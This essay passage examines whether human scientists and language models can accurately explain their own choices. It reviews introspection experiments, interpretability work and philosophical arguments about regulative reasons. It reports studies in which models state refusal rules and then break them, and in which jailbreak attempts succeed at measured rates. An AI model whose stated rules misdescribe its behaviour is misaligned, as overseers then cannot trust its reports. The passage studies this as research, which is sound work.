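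In the published version, Liu, Jovanovic and colleagues (2025) report that the model, trained only on square grids, also correctly classified a related kind of material with a different crystal structure. What it learned was therefore useful beyond its training examples.

Liu and colleagues describe their method as bottling experts' intuition. The experts contributed that intuition mainly by choosing a promising family of compounds and 12 features that chemists understand. The labels came from comparing each compound's measured or calculated electronic structure with a standard pattern, so they are closer to facts about materials than to anyone's taste in research. Because the model could only combine the 12 features, anything it found was likely to make sense to a chemist. Engineers could restrict a model of research trained on outcomes in the same way, by giving it only inputs that scientists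 have names for.

### Asking a model how it chooses

Fitting a rule takes many choices and some analysis, so asking the model would be quicker. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether language models can answer correctly. The researchers invented 100 choosers, each of whom picked between two items of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. The items differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each chooser had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices from each chooser, without including the weights.

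Both models learned the preferences well. The weights fitted to their new choices correlated with the weights the researchers had assigned at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at any choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the correct weights for half the choosers and tested them on the other half. The table shows the correlations between reported and fitted weights.

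| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice at reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the researchers had not instilled, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences the researchers had not instilled, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models serve the same purpose as the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. These models had the same general knowledge as the fine-tuned ones but had not learned the preferences, and their guesses were almost useless. Common sense didn't help because Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The fine-tuned models must therefore have got their answers from what they learned about the choices.

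This is surprising, because the training data contained no reasons. Training on a scientist's picks alone can evidently give a model some ability to describe how it chooses, at least when the options come as a table of named attributes. This should hold whether the labels record preferences or outcomes, since the fine-tuning would work in the same way if researchers replaced "the flat Macbeth chose" with "the flat that sold for more".

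Plunkett and colleagues point out that 0.74 and 0.75 are close to the best figure they know of for people, about 0.80, from Morris and colleagues' study of choices between homes. The comparison is rough for several reasons. The models practised on 50 sets of correct answers, whereas Morris and colleagues only told people to pay attention to how they chose. Without practice, the models' figures were 0.54 and 0.50. Plunkett and colleagues also averaged ten reports for each chooser, which removes some random error, and calculated one correlation across all the choosers instead of one for each.

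The models could also score well by knowing only whether each attribute counted for or against an item. If the true weights were spread evenly between −100 and 100, and a model reported 100 for every positive weight and −100 for every negative one, its reports would have a correlation of about 0.87 with the true weights (the average size of a weight, 50, divided by the standard deviation, 57.7). This is higher than either model achieved, even though those reports don't show which attributes matter most. People choosing a home mostly agree that less traffic is better, so they would gain less from knowing the direction of each preference.

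Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on newer models. They trained Qwen3 models with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the choices of 100 characters. All of them eventually learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between their fitted weights and the assigned ones, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. The reports of the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their actual preferences, and Atkinson and colleagues can't explain why. Among the Gemma 4 models, only one with 31 billion parameters became strongly accurate in its reports.

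Accurate self-reports can also develop much later than good choices. The researchers adjusted the training of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it after 1,000 and 3,000 steps. Between the two tests, the correlation between its choices and the assigned weights rose from 0.82 to 0.92, while the accuracy of its self-reports rose from 0.25 to 0.83. Someone who tested only the choices would have seen little change and missed the large improvement in the model's explanations. An imitation-trained model that agrees with the laboratory head could likewise give a good or a useless account of why.

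### Does a correct report have to come from introspection?

Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting, that is, examining their own decisions. Learning the choices might also have taught the models a fact such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings", which they could repeat without introspecting.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard. They argue that a test of introspection must be impossible to pass using the input alone, and that the model must represent its own internal states instead of merely being affected by them. They re-examined an experiment in which language models had learned to predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input text predicted the labels at least as well. The models could therefore have succeeded without any knowledge of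 themselves, just as Nisbett and Wilson's observers could guess the readers' reports.

Singh and colleagues accept that Plunkett and colleagues controlled well for guesses based on the input, but note that the models' reports may be stored knowledge. For the student, the source of a report matters less than whether it is true. He could use the fact that the head prefers quick results even if she had learned it from a colleague who studied her decisions. But if further training changed a model's choices and not its stored description of them, its reports would become false without sounding any different, so someone would have to keep checking them against new choices.

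### Experiments on a model that nobody can do on a scientist

A researcher can give a model the same choice again with one thing changed. In the plan for expert reviewers, for example, he can change the time per search from a week to an hour and compare the two answers. If he starts a new conversation each time, the first answer won't influence the second. The laboratory head would remember the original proposal and might try to be consistent. Nisbett and Wilson could measure only average effects across many readers, but with a model a researcher can measure the effect on a single choice.

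These tests are harder to interpret with real proposals than with tables of attributes. A plan that takes an hour per search also sounds cheaper, so the model may have responded to the cost. The researcher also has to think of the right thing to change, or use a program to look for changes that matter, as Ludwig and Mullainathan did.

Researchers can also go back to an earlier version of the model, if its developers saved one. Atkinson and colleagues had kept versions of the Qwen3 model from before and after its reports became accurate, so they could compare the two. Historians can't question Hans Krebs as he was in the summer of 1936. Saved versions of a model trained on research choices could show when it began to favour quick projects and which training examples came just before.

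Researchers can also alter the parts of a model that produce its choices. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Atkinson and colleagues left the original Qwen3 model unchanged and stored the new preferences in adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters attached to its layers. They could then remove the adapters a few layers at a time to locate the preferences. In the version with accurate reports, the preferences were about five or six layers earlier than in the other version.

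The researchers suspect that a model can report a preference only if the preference is available early enough for the later layers, which put things into words, to use it. They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences accurately when all 40 of its layers were trained. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model reported its preferences much better and still learned to choose well. Engineers may therefore be able to make a model more explicable by controlling where it stores what it learns, without giving it examples of reasons to imitate.

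Atkinson and colleagues then asked whether accurate reports come from the same source as the choices. They built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character's preferences, one on top of the early version of Qwen3 and the other on top of the later version. The researchers estimated how much each part of the new adapters contributed to choosing and to reporting. Contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38 in both the models with accurate reports and those with inaccurate ones. Contributions to choosing also peaked there in the models with accurate reports, but peaked at layer 49 in the others. The similarity between the two patterns of contributions, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns, averaged 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others.

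These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also tested the idea directly. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that the models' choices and reports had a common cause, but nobody can run such a test on the laboratory head.

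The method can't yet reliably judge a single model. It can tell the groups apart, but scores varied widely within each group and the groups overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues also say that a low score is only weak evidence against a model's report. All the models in the experiment chose things like hotels and washing machines by five numerical attributes, which is far simpler than choosing a research project.

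Other researchers try to work out what individual parts of a network represent. Neurons, a network's basic units, often seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers used sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that translate the neurons' activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can account for a model's behaviour in about as few parts as these features can, so the translation may not be necessary. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons represented the step from the city to the state, and altering them could change the answer.

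Grammar and geography have right answers that anyone can check, and researchers know roughly which steps to look for, but nobody has an agreed list of steps for judging a research proposal. An accurate description of the neurons involved could be too long to use, like a full list of a chess master's patterns. To help the student, someone would have to summarise it in words and then check the summary, perhaps by changing those neurons and seeing whether the choice changes as expected.

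These experiments also require access to the model's parameters. Atkinson and colleagues could look inside Qwen3 because its developers had published its parameters. Plunkett and colleagues could fine-tune and question GPT-4o but could not look inside it, because OpenAI keeps its parameters private. A laboratory that uses a company's model to choose projects can change a proposal and ask the model again, but it may be no more able to look inside the model than inside a scientist's head.

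## What giving reasons does besides reporting causes

When the laboratory head explains why she chose the citation tools, her student accepts a sentence or two and starts work, without asking how her brain produced the choice. Some philosophers think people should accept the same kind of explanation from machines. Others reply that a person who gives a reason describes her last decision and also leads people to expect certain decisions from her in future.

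### Do people ask more of machines than of one another?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold decision-making software to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. People rely on hunches, are often wrong about their own motives, and can think up a justification afterwards. They explain their decisions by citing beliefs and desires, such as wanting to save money for a house, and nobody expects them to describe what their neurons were doing. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of software should stay at the same level, for example by listing the factors that counted most, instead of describing its inner workings.

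Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in order to reject it:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If so, people are mistaken to worry that these systems should be more transparent.
3. So people are mistaken to worry about this.

Premise 1 is stronger than the evidence on self-reports supports. People often misreport their reasons, but the participants who chose between homes described quite accurately how much weight they gave each factor, while a model that outputs only a label gives no account of its choice.

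Hill attacks premise 2 instead. Two decision makers can be equally opaque, yet one can be much more dangerous. However obscure human thinking is, no person will decide to turn the universe into paper clips, but some writers on AI fear that a machine might carry out its instructions in some such bizarre way. Hill's more ordinary worry is that AI will find new forms of discrimination and new ways to hide them. The hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, while those in AI systems change quickly and depend on each system's data and goals. Hill concludes that how much transparency people should demand depends on how stable, uniform and safe the hidden processes are.

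Human research taste is less stable and uniform than Hill's general picture suggests. The chemists at Novartis, for example, often disagreed with one another and with their own earlier decisions. But colleagues know which mistakes to look for in a laboratory head, such as favouring her own students or following fashion. If a model marked down every proposal that contained a semicolon, people might not think to check for that for a long time.

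*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends a higher standard for machines in two situations. One is when a fault in the design explains what went wrong. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after a sensor failed and software that relied heavily on that sensor pushed the plane's nose down. One could say that the software "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it, but engineers who want to prevent another crash need to know that the design depended on one sensor. Similarly, a model might seem to have rejected a proposal because it doubted the budget, when the software had cut off the budget page.

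Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that explanations of this kind can matter for people too, such as when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But scientists usually don't understand the brain well enough to give such explanations. Engineers can often inspect and change software, and they are responsible for what they build. This is a reason to demand more from machines, but it doesn't make human taste easier to explain. If anything, this reasoning depends on machines being easier to examine.

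Their other case is what they call a proper black box, a system whose grounds for a decision nobody can express as beliefs or reasons. They imagine a network that recognises dogs partly by calculating x₁⁷ · x₄ · ∛x₅ / x₂³, where each x is the colour of one pixel. Another program might produce a simple explanation that roughly matches what the network does, but they say nobody could verify that it captured the network's real grounds. A researcher could still check whether the explanation predicts the network's answers on new pictures, and that may be enough for a student who wants to use the explanation.

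### Reasons that people live up to

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, makes the strongest case that human explanations have something that explanations of AI lack. Peters accepts that people often give reasons that did not cause their decisions. But stating a reason can change what they do next:

1. Someone explains a decision by giving a reason, which may be wrong.
2. Her listeners expect her to act on that reason in future, and may criticise her if she doesn't.
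3. She tries to make her later decisions fit what she said.
4. The reason therefore begins to influence her decisions, and her explanation becomes a better guide to them.

A reason that works this way is a regulative reason. It cannot change what caused the original decision, so an inaccurate account of that decision stays inaccurate. But the same account may become accurate for later decisions.

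Peters compares this with software that predicts whether a convict will reoffend. Suppose age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, and the software relies on ethnicity. A second program, built to explain the first, might report that the prediction depended on age. That explanation would often fit the predictions, but it would be false until a programmer noticed. By contrast, a human official who wrongly said that she had relied on age would tend to start relying on it.

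Some of Peters's evidence comes from follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. When researchers later asked people to choose again between the same two faces, those who had defended the wrong photograph kept choosing that face. In a study of political opinions, researchers misled people about how they had rated a policy statement. Many accepted the false rating as their own, and the change in their opinions was still there a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for the false rating.

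These results show that people stick to a choice they have defended, but not that they apply the reason they gave to new cases. Someone who explained that she liked a woman's earrings may pick the same photograph next time only because she remembers it as her choice, and still ignore earrings in the next fifty pairs. The participants had originally preferred the other face, so the experiments also show that people can commit themselves to a mistake.

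Peters also points out that people rarely accuse one another of acting against their stated reasons. If a recruiter turned down one applicant for lack of experience and then hired someone with less, her colleagues would object. Since such objections are uncommon, Peters infers that people usually live up to their reasons. But colleagues can object only if they notice the inconsistency. Researchers had to analyze thousands of decisions to show how poorly the Novartis chemists' reports matched their choices.

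Peters expects regulative reasons to work best where other people regularly check decisions, as in medicine and the courts, and acknowledges that weakness of will can interfere. A laboratory head whose student sees all her decisions is in a similar position, but an anonymous grant reviewer is not, because hardly anyone will compare one review with the next.

### "I fund only what can fail within a year"

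Suppose the head also runs a small fund and tells applicants that she funds a project only if it includes a test that could show within a year that the idea doesn't work. At first this isn't true. Only 11 of the last 20 projects she funded had such a test, about the same share as among those she rejected.

After she announces the rule, she wants to fund a five-year survey. A colleague objects, and she asks for a short pilot study instead. Of the next 20 projects she funds, 17 include an early test. Her statement would have misled the student about her past decisions, but it is a fairly good guide to her new ones.

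The increase from 11 to 17 does not prove that she is following her rule, because applicants heard it too and may have added early tests to all their proposals. The student should also look at the proposals she rejected. If 17 in 20 of those had early tests as well, he still learns nothing from the rule about how she chooses. He should also have someone who doesn't know her decisions judge which proposals qualify, because almost any project has something that could fail within a year, and a head who badly wants to fund a project will probably find it.

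Even a rule she follows perfectly may leave most of her taste unexplained. If she can fund three of 100 proposals and 30 meet her rule, the rule reduces the possible sets of three from 161,700 to 4,060. She has to choose among these by some other means, perhaps a feeling that one project is promising.

Good evidence on how well scientists keep to criteria they have announced is hard to find. The closest case so far is the Novartis chemist who worked from a written list, but that was one person over two months, with the list at hand. A head who announced her rule three years ago may have forgotten how she worded it.

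Following the rule could also make her choices worse. If she was using unstated judgment to pick good long-term projects, she will now turn some of them down because she can't defend them. Her choices would then be easier to explain partly because she had stopped using some of her taste.

### Whether models keep to rules they state

Peters was writing about pairs of programs in which one makes decisions and the other explains them, and the explanations can't affect later decisions. Peters adds that letting them do so would often defeat the purpose, because if a simple explanation could determine the decisions, nobody would need the complex program. But a reason can limit choices without fully determining them, as the head's rule does. A language model can also both choose and explain, so its explanations could in principle affect its later choices.

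By default, the connection between the rules a model states and what it does is weak. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) asked four models to state their rules for 45 categories of harmful request, then checked in separate conversations whether they followed them.

| Model | Average share of responses that fitted the stated rule | Categories with no testable rule |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80.0% | 13 |
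| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.4% | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 0 |

In most violations, a model said it would refuse every request of a certain kind, then answered one. The most consistent model, o4-mini, was also the only one that sometimes failed to state a clear rule. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes models that weighted truthfulness differently when the wording of the prompt changed, even though the lie and its consequences stayed the same.

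The four models Mittal tested are well behind the best ones now available. The test also differed from the situation Peters describes, because the models could not see their rules when they answered the requests. A laboratory head who had forgotten her announcement wouldn't follow it either. The obvious remedy is to save a model's stated reason and include it in the instructions for every later choice.

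Models don't always follow such instructions. In the TASTE study of AI safety proposals, Baig and colleagues gave models the same written guidance as human judges, which told them not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. When models compared two proposals written for the same question, the question still seemed to drive 42% of their justifications. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs.

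Engineers can also train a model to follow the rules it states. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) asked a small language model how it handled a certain type of request, and separately gave it a request of that type. Copies of the model then scored whether the response followed the stated rule. The researchers used these scores to change the model's stated rules to fit its behaviour, its behaviour to fit the rules, or both. Changing behaviour to fit a stated rule is very close to what Peters said explanation programs could not do.

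The researchers also tested whether the rules helped an outside model predict which of 400 borderline requests the trained model would refuse. A score of 1 means that seeing the rule removed all the outside model's errors, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse. The score was −0.09 before training. Training only the behaviour cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 15% to 0.5%, but it also lowered the score to −0.29. Training both the behaviour and the rules raised the score to 0.66, and 3.5% of the attempts succeeded.

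So behaviour can improve without the stated rules predicting it any better. This could happen with the head too, if her announcement made her more careful in general but didn't make her stick to the one-year limit.

Pres and colleagues also found that models tended to drift towards a single rule, "be safe", for every situation. A model can follow this rule by its own standards without helping anyone predict what it will do, much like a scientist who says she looks for depth. The researchers had to make the model state what it would refuse, what it would do and under what conditions. They warn that training a model to match its explanations may discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words. For research taste, the lost strategies might be those Polanyi would call tacit.

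Some philosophers would say that a model trained this way still has no commitments. According to *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, being committed to a norm requires both a tendency to comply with it and a readiness to criticise oneself or accept criticism for breaking it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly argues that a model's reports about itself can be reliable without counting as commitments that others can challenge and that the model must justify or revise.

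The student could predict a model's choices without settling this, because a dependable tendency would be enough. But being able to challenge someone is useful when a rule fails to predict a choice. If the head funds a project that breaks her rule, the student can ask why, and she may tell him that she makes exceptions for data nobody can collect later. Her answer gives him a better rule and commits her to a new statement. A model can also give a reason for an exception when challenged, but the reason will affect its later choices only if someone saves it or trains the model on it.

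### What researchers gain by discussing proposals

The TASTE study also shows what happens when scientists exchange reasons. Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers judge 135 proposals written by a language model, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers independently scored each set of three, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. The study measured how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion.

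Comparing the two pairs is a good way to test whether reasons carry information, because people can persuade each other with reasons that carry none. Zerilli and colleagues describe an experiment in which people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let someone in if they said "because I have to make copies", which was true of everyone in the queue. If two researchers persuaded each other only with reasons like that, we wouldn't expect them to end up closer to the other pair.

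Baig and colleagues emphasise that agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% after it, where chance is 50%. But the 68% covers only judgments in which the researcher was strongly confident, while the 53% covers every judgment, and the full results are less impressive.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
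| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, agreement did not rise. Among strongly confident judgments it rose by nine points, but this compares 76 judgments with 65, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups also contain different judgments, because researchers could change their confidence after talking. Some may have learned which of their opinions they could defend and marked only those as strong. That would be useful, but it wouldn't mean they had come to share another person's taste.

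Baig and colleagues also break down the results by researcher. Agreement was higher for all seven who made strongly confident judgments after discussion. However, one of them supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons in this analysis, and that person's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. None of the others supplied more than eight.

Another result gives some evidence that discussion helps. If talking helped only by cancelling out random errors, averaging two partners' original scores should have worked as well. Averaging produced 57% agreement, no better than the strongly confident scores had before discussion. Baig and colleagues conclude that the conversations added something the scores did not contain. This seems plausible, but the average was tested on only 44 comparisons.

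The recordings show why the researchers disagreed. A language model summarised 129 disagreements, devised a list of causes and assigned each disagreement to one of them.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty, or different ways of combining them | 21% |
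| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| The researchers were unsure how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

People who disagree can clear up a misreading by talking, or learn about a paper they have missed. Misreadings, missed papers, confusing text and uncertainty about the question together account for 37% of the disagreements. Different expectations and different weights account for another 44%, and talking may clarify these differences without resolving them. If one researcher expects a technique to generalise and another doesn't, each can say so, but they may need an experiment to find out who is right.

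In one conversation, the researchers discussed a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules, leave detectable traces. One researcher liked it as a simple first step. The other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal. Afterwards, the first researcher gave the two proposals equal scores but still slightly preferred the jailbreak one, while the second still ranked the other proposal higher.

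This conversation did not bring them closer to agreement, but it may have explained their tastes very well. Each now knows that one of them values a solid first step and the other values novelty, and could probably use this to guess how the other would judge the next proposal. Baig and colleagues showed that exchanging reasons does not reliably make researchers choose alike, but they did not test how well researchers come to understand one another's choices. They could have done so by asking each researcher to predict a partner's scores on new proposals before and after talking.

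### Completing a colleague's explanation

The second researcher in that conversation complained that the first proposal was "just executing the prompt". This would mean little to most people, but another AI safety researcher can work out that the plan takes the obvious next step and adds no new idea. If the laboratory head says that expert reviewers would be a bottleneck, a colleague's training lets them infer that each search must wait for a busy person, so the team will finish fewer searches and learn more slowly.

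A short explanation that is enough for a colleague can be useless to an outsider, so you can't tell from the words alone how much a listener can learn from it.

Shared training may also supply reasons that the expert has forgotten. Peters argues that many expert intuitions began as conscious reasoning that became automatic with practice. A scientist may have learned in her first year why every experiment needs a comparison group, and now just feel uneasy when one is missing. If she can't say why, she can find the reason in a textbook or ask a colleague. Peters thinks this makes an expert's hidden processes less troubling than a machine's, because other people once examined the reasons behind them, but accepts that experts can absorb prejudices in the same way. The contrast is weaker for a model trained to copy experts, since some of its habits would come from people who learned them through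 conscious reasoning.

But a listener can complete an explanation wrongly. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object to unexplained algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (described in Young, 2022). When the head says "bottleneck", her colleague may supply his own reason for disliking expert reviewers and assume it is hers. The AI safety researchers shared a field and much of its vocabulary, but still differed in how much weight they gave importance and novelty. Two people can therefore agree that a project is "important" and later be surprised by each other's choices.

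The same thing can happen with a model's explanation. Language models learn from human writing, so their explanations use words scientists know, and a scientist will naturally fill in the gaps as she would for a colleague. If a model's output describes a plan as a bottleneck, she may assume that the model would approve the plan once the reviewers became faster, and that it will apply the same reasoning next week. Peters warns that reasons from AI systems can win trust this way, because people are used to hearing reasons from someone who will try to live up to them. The scientist should therefore check both assumptions against the model's further choices.
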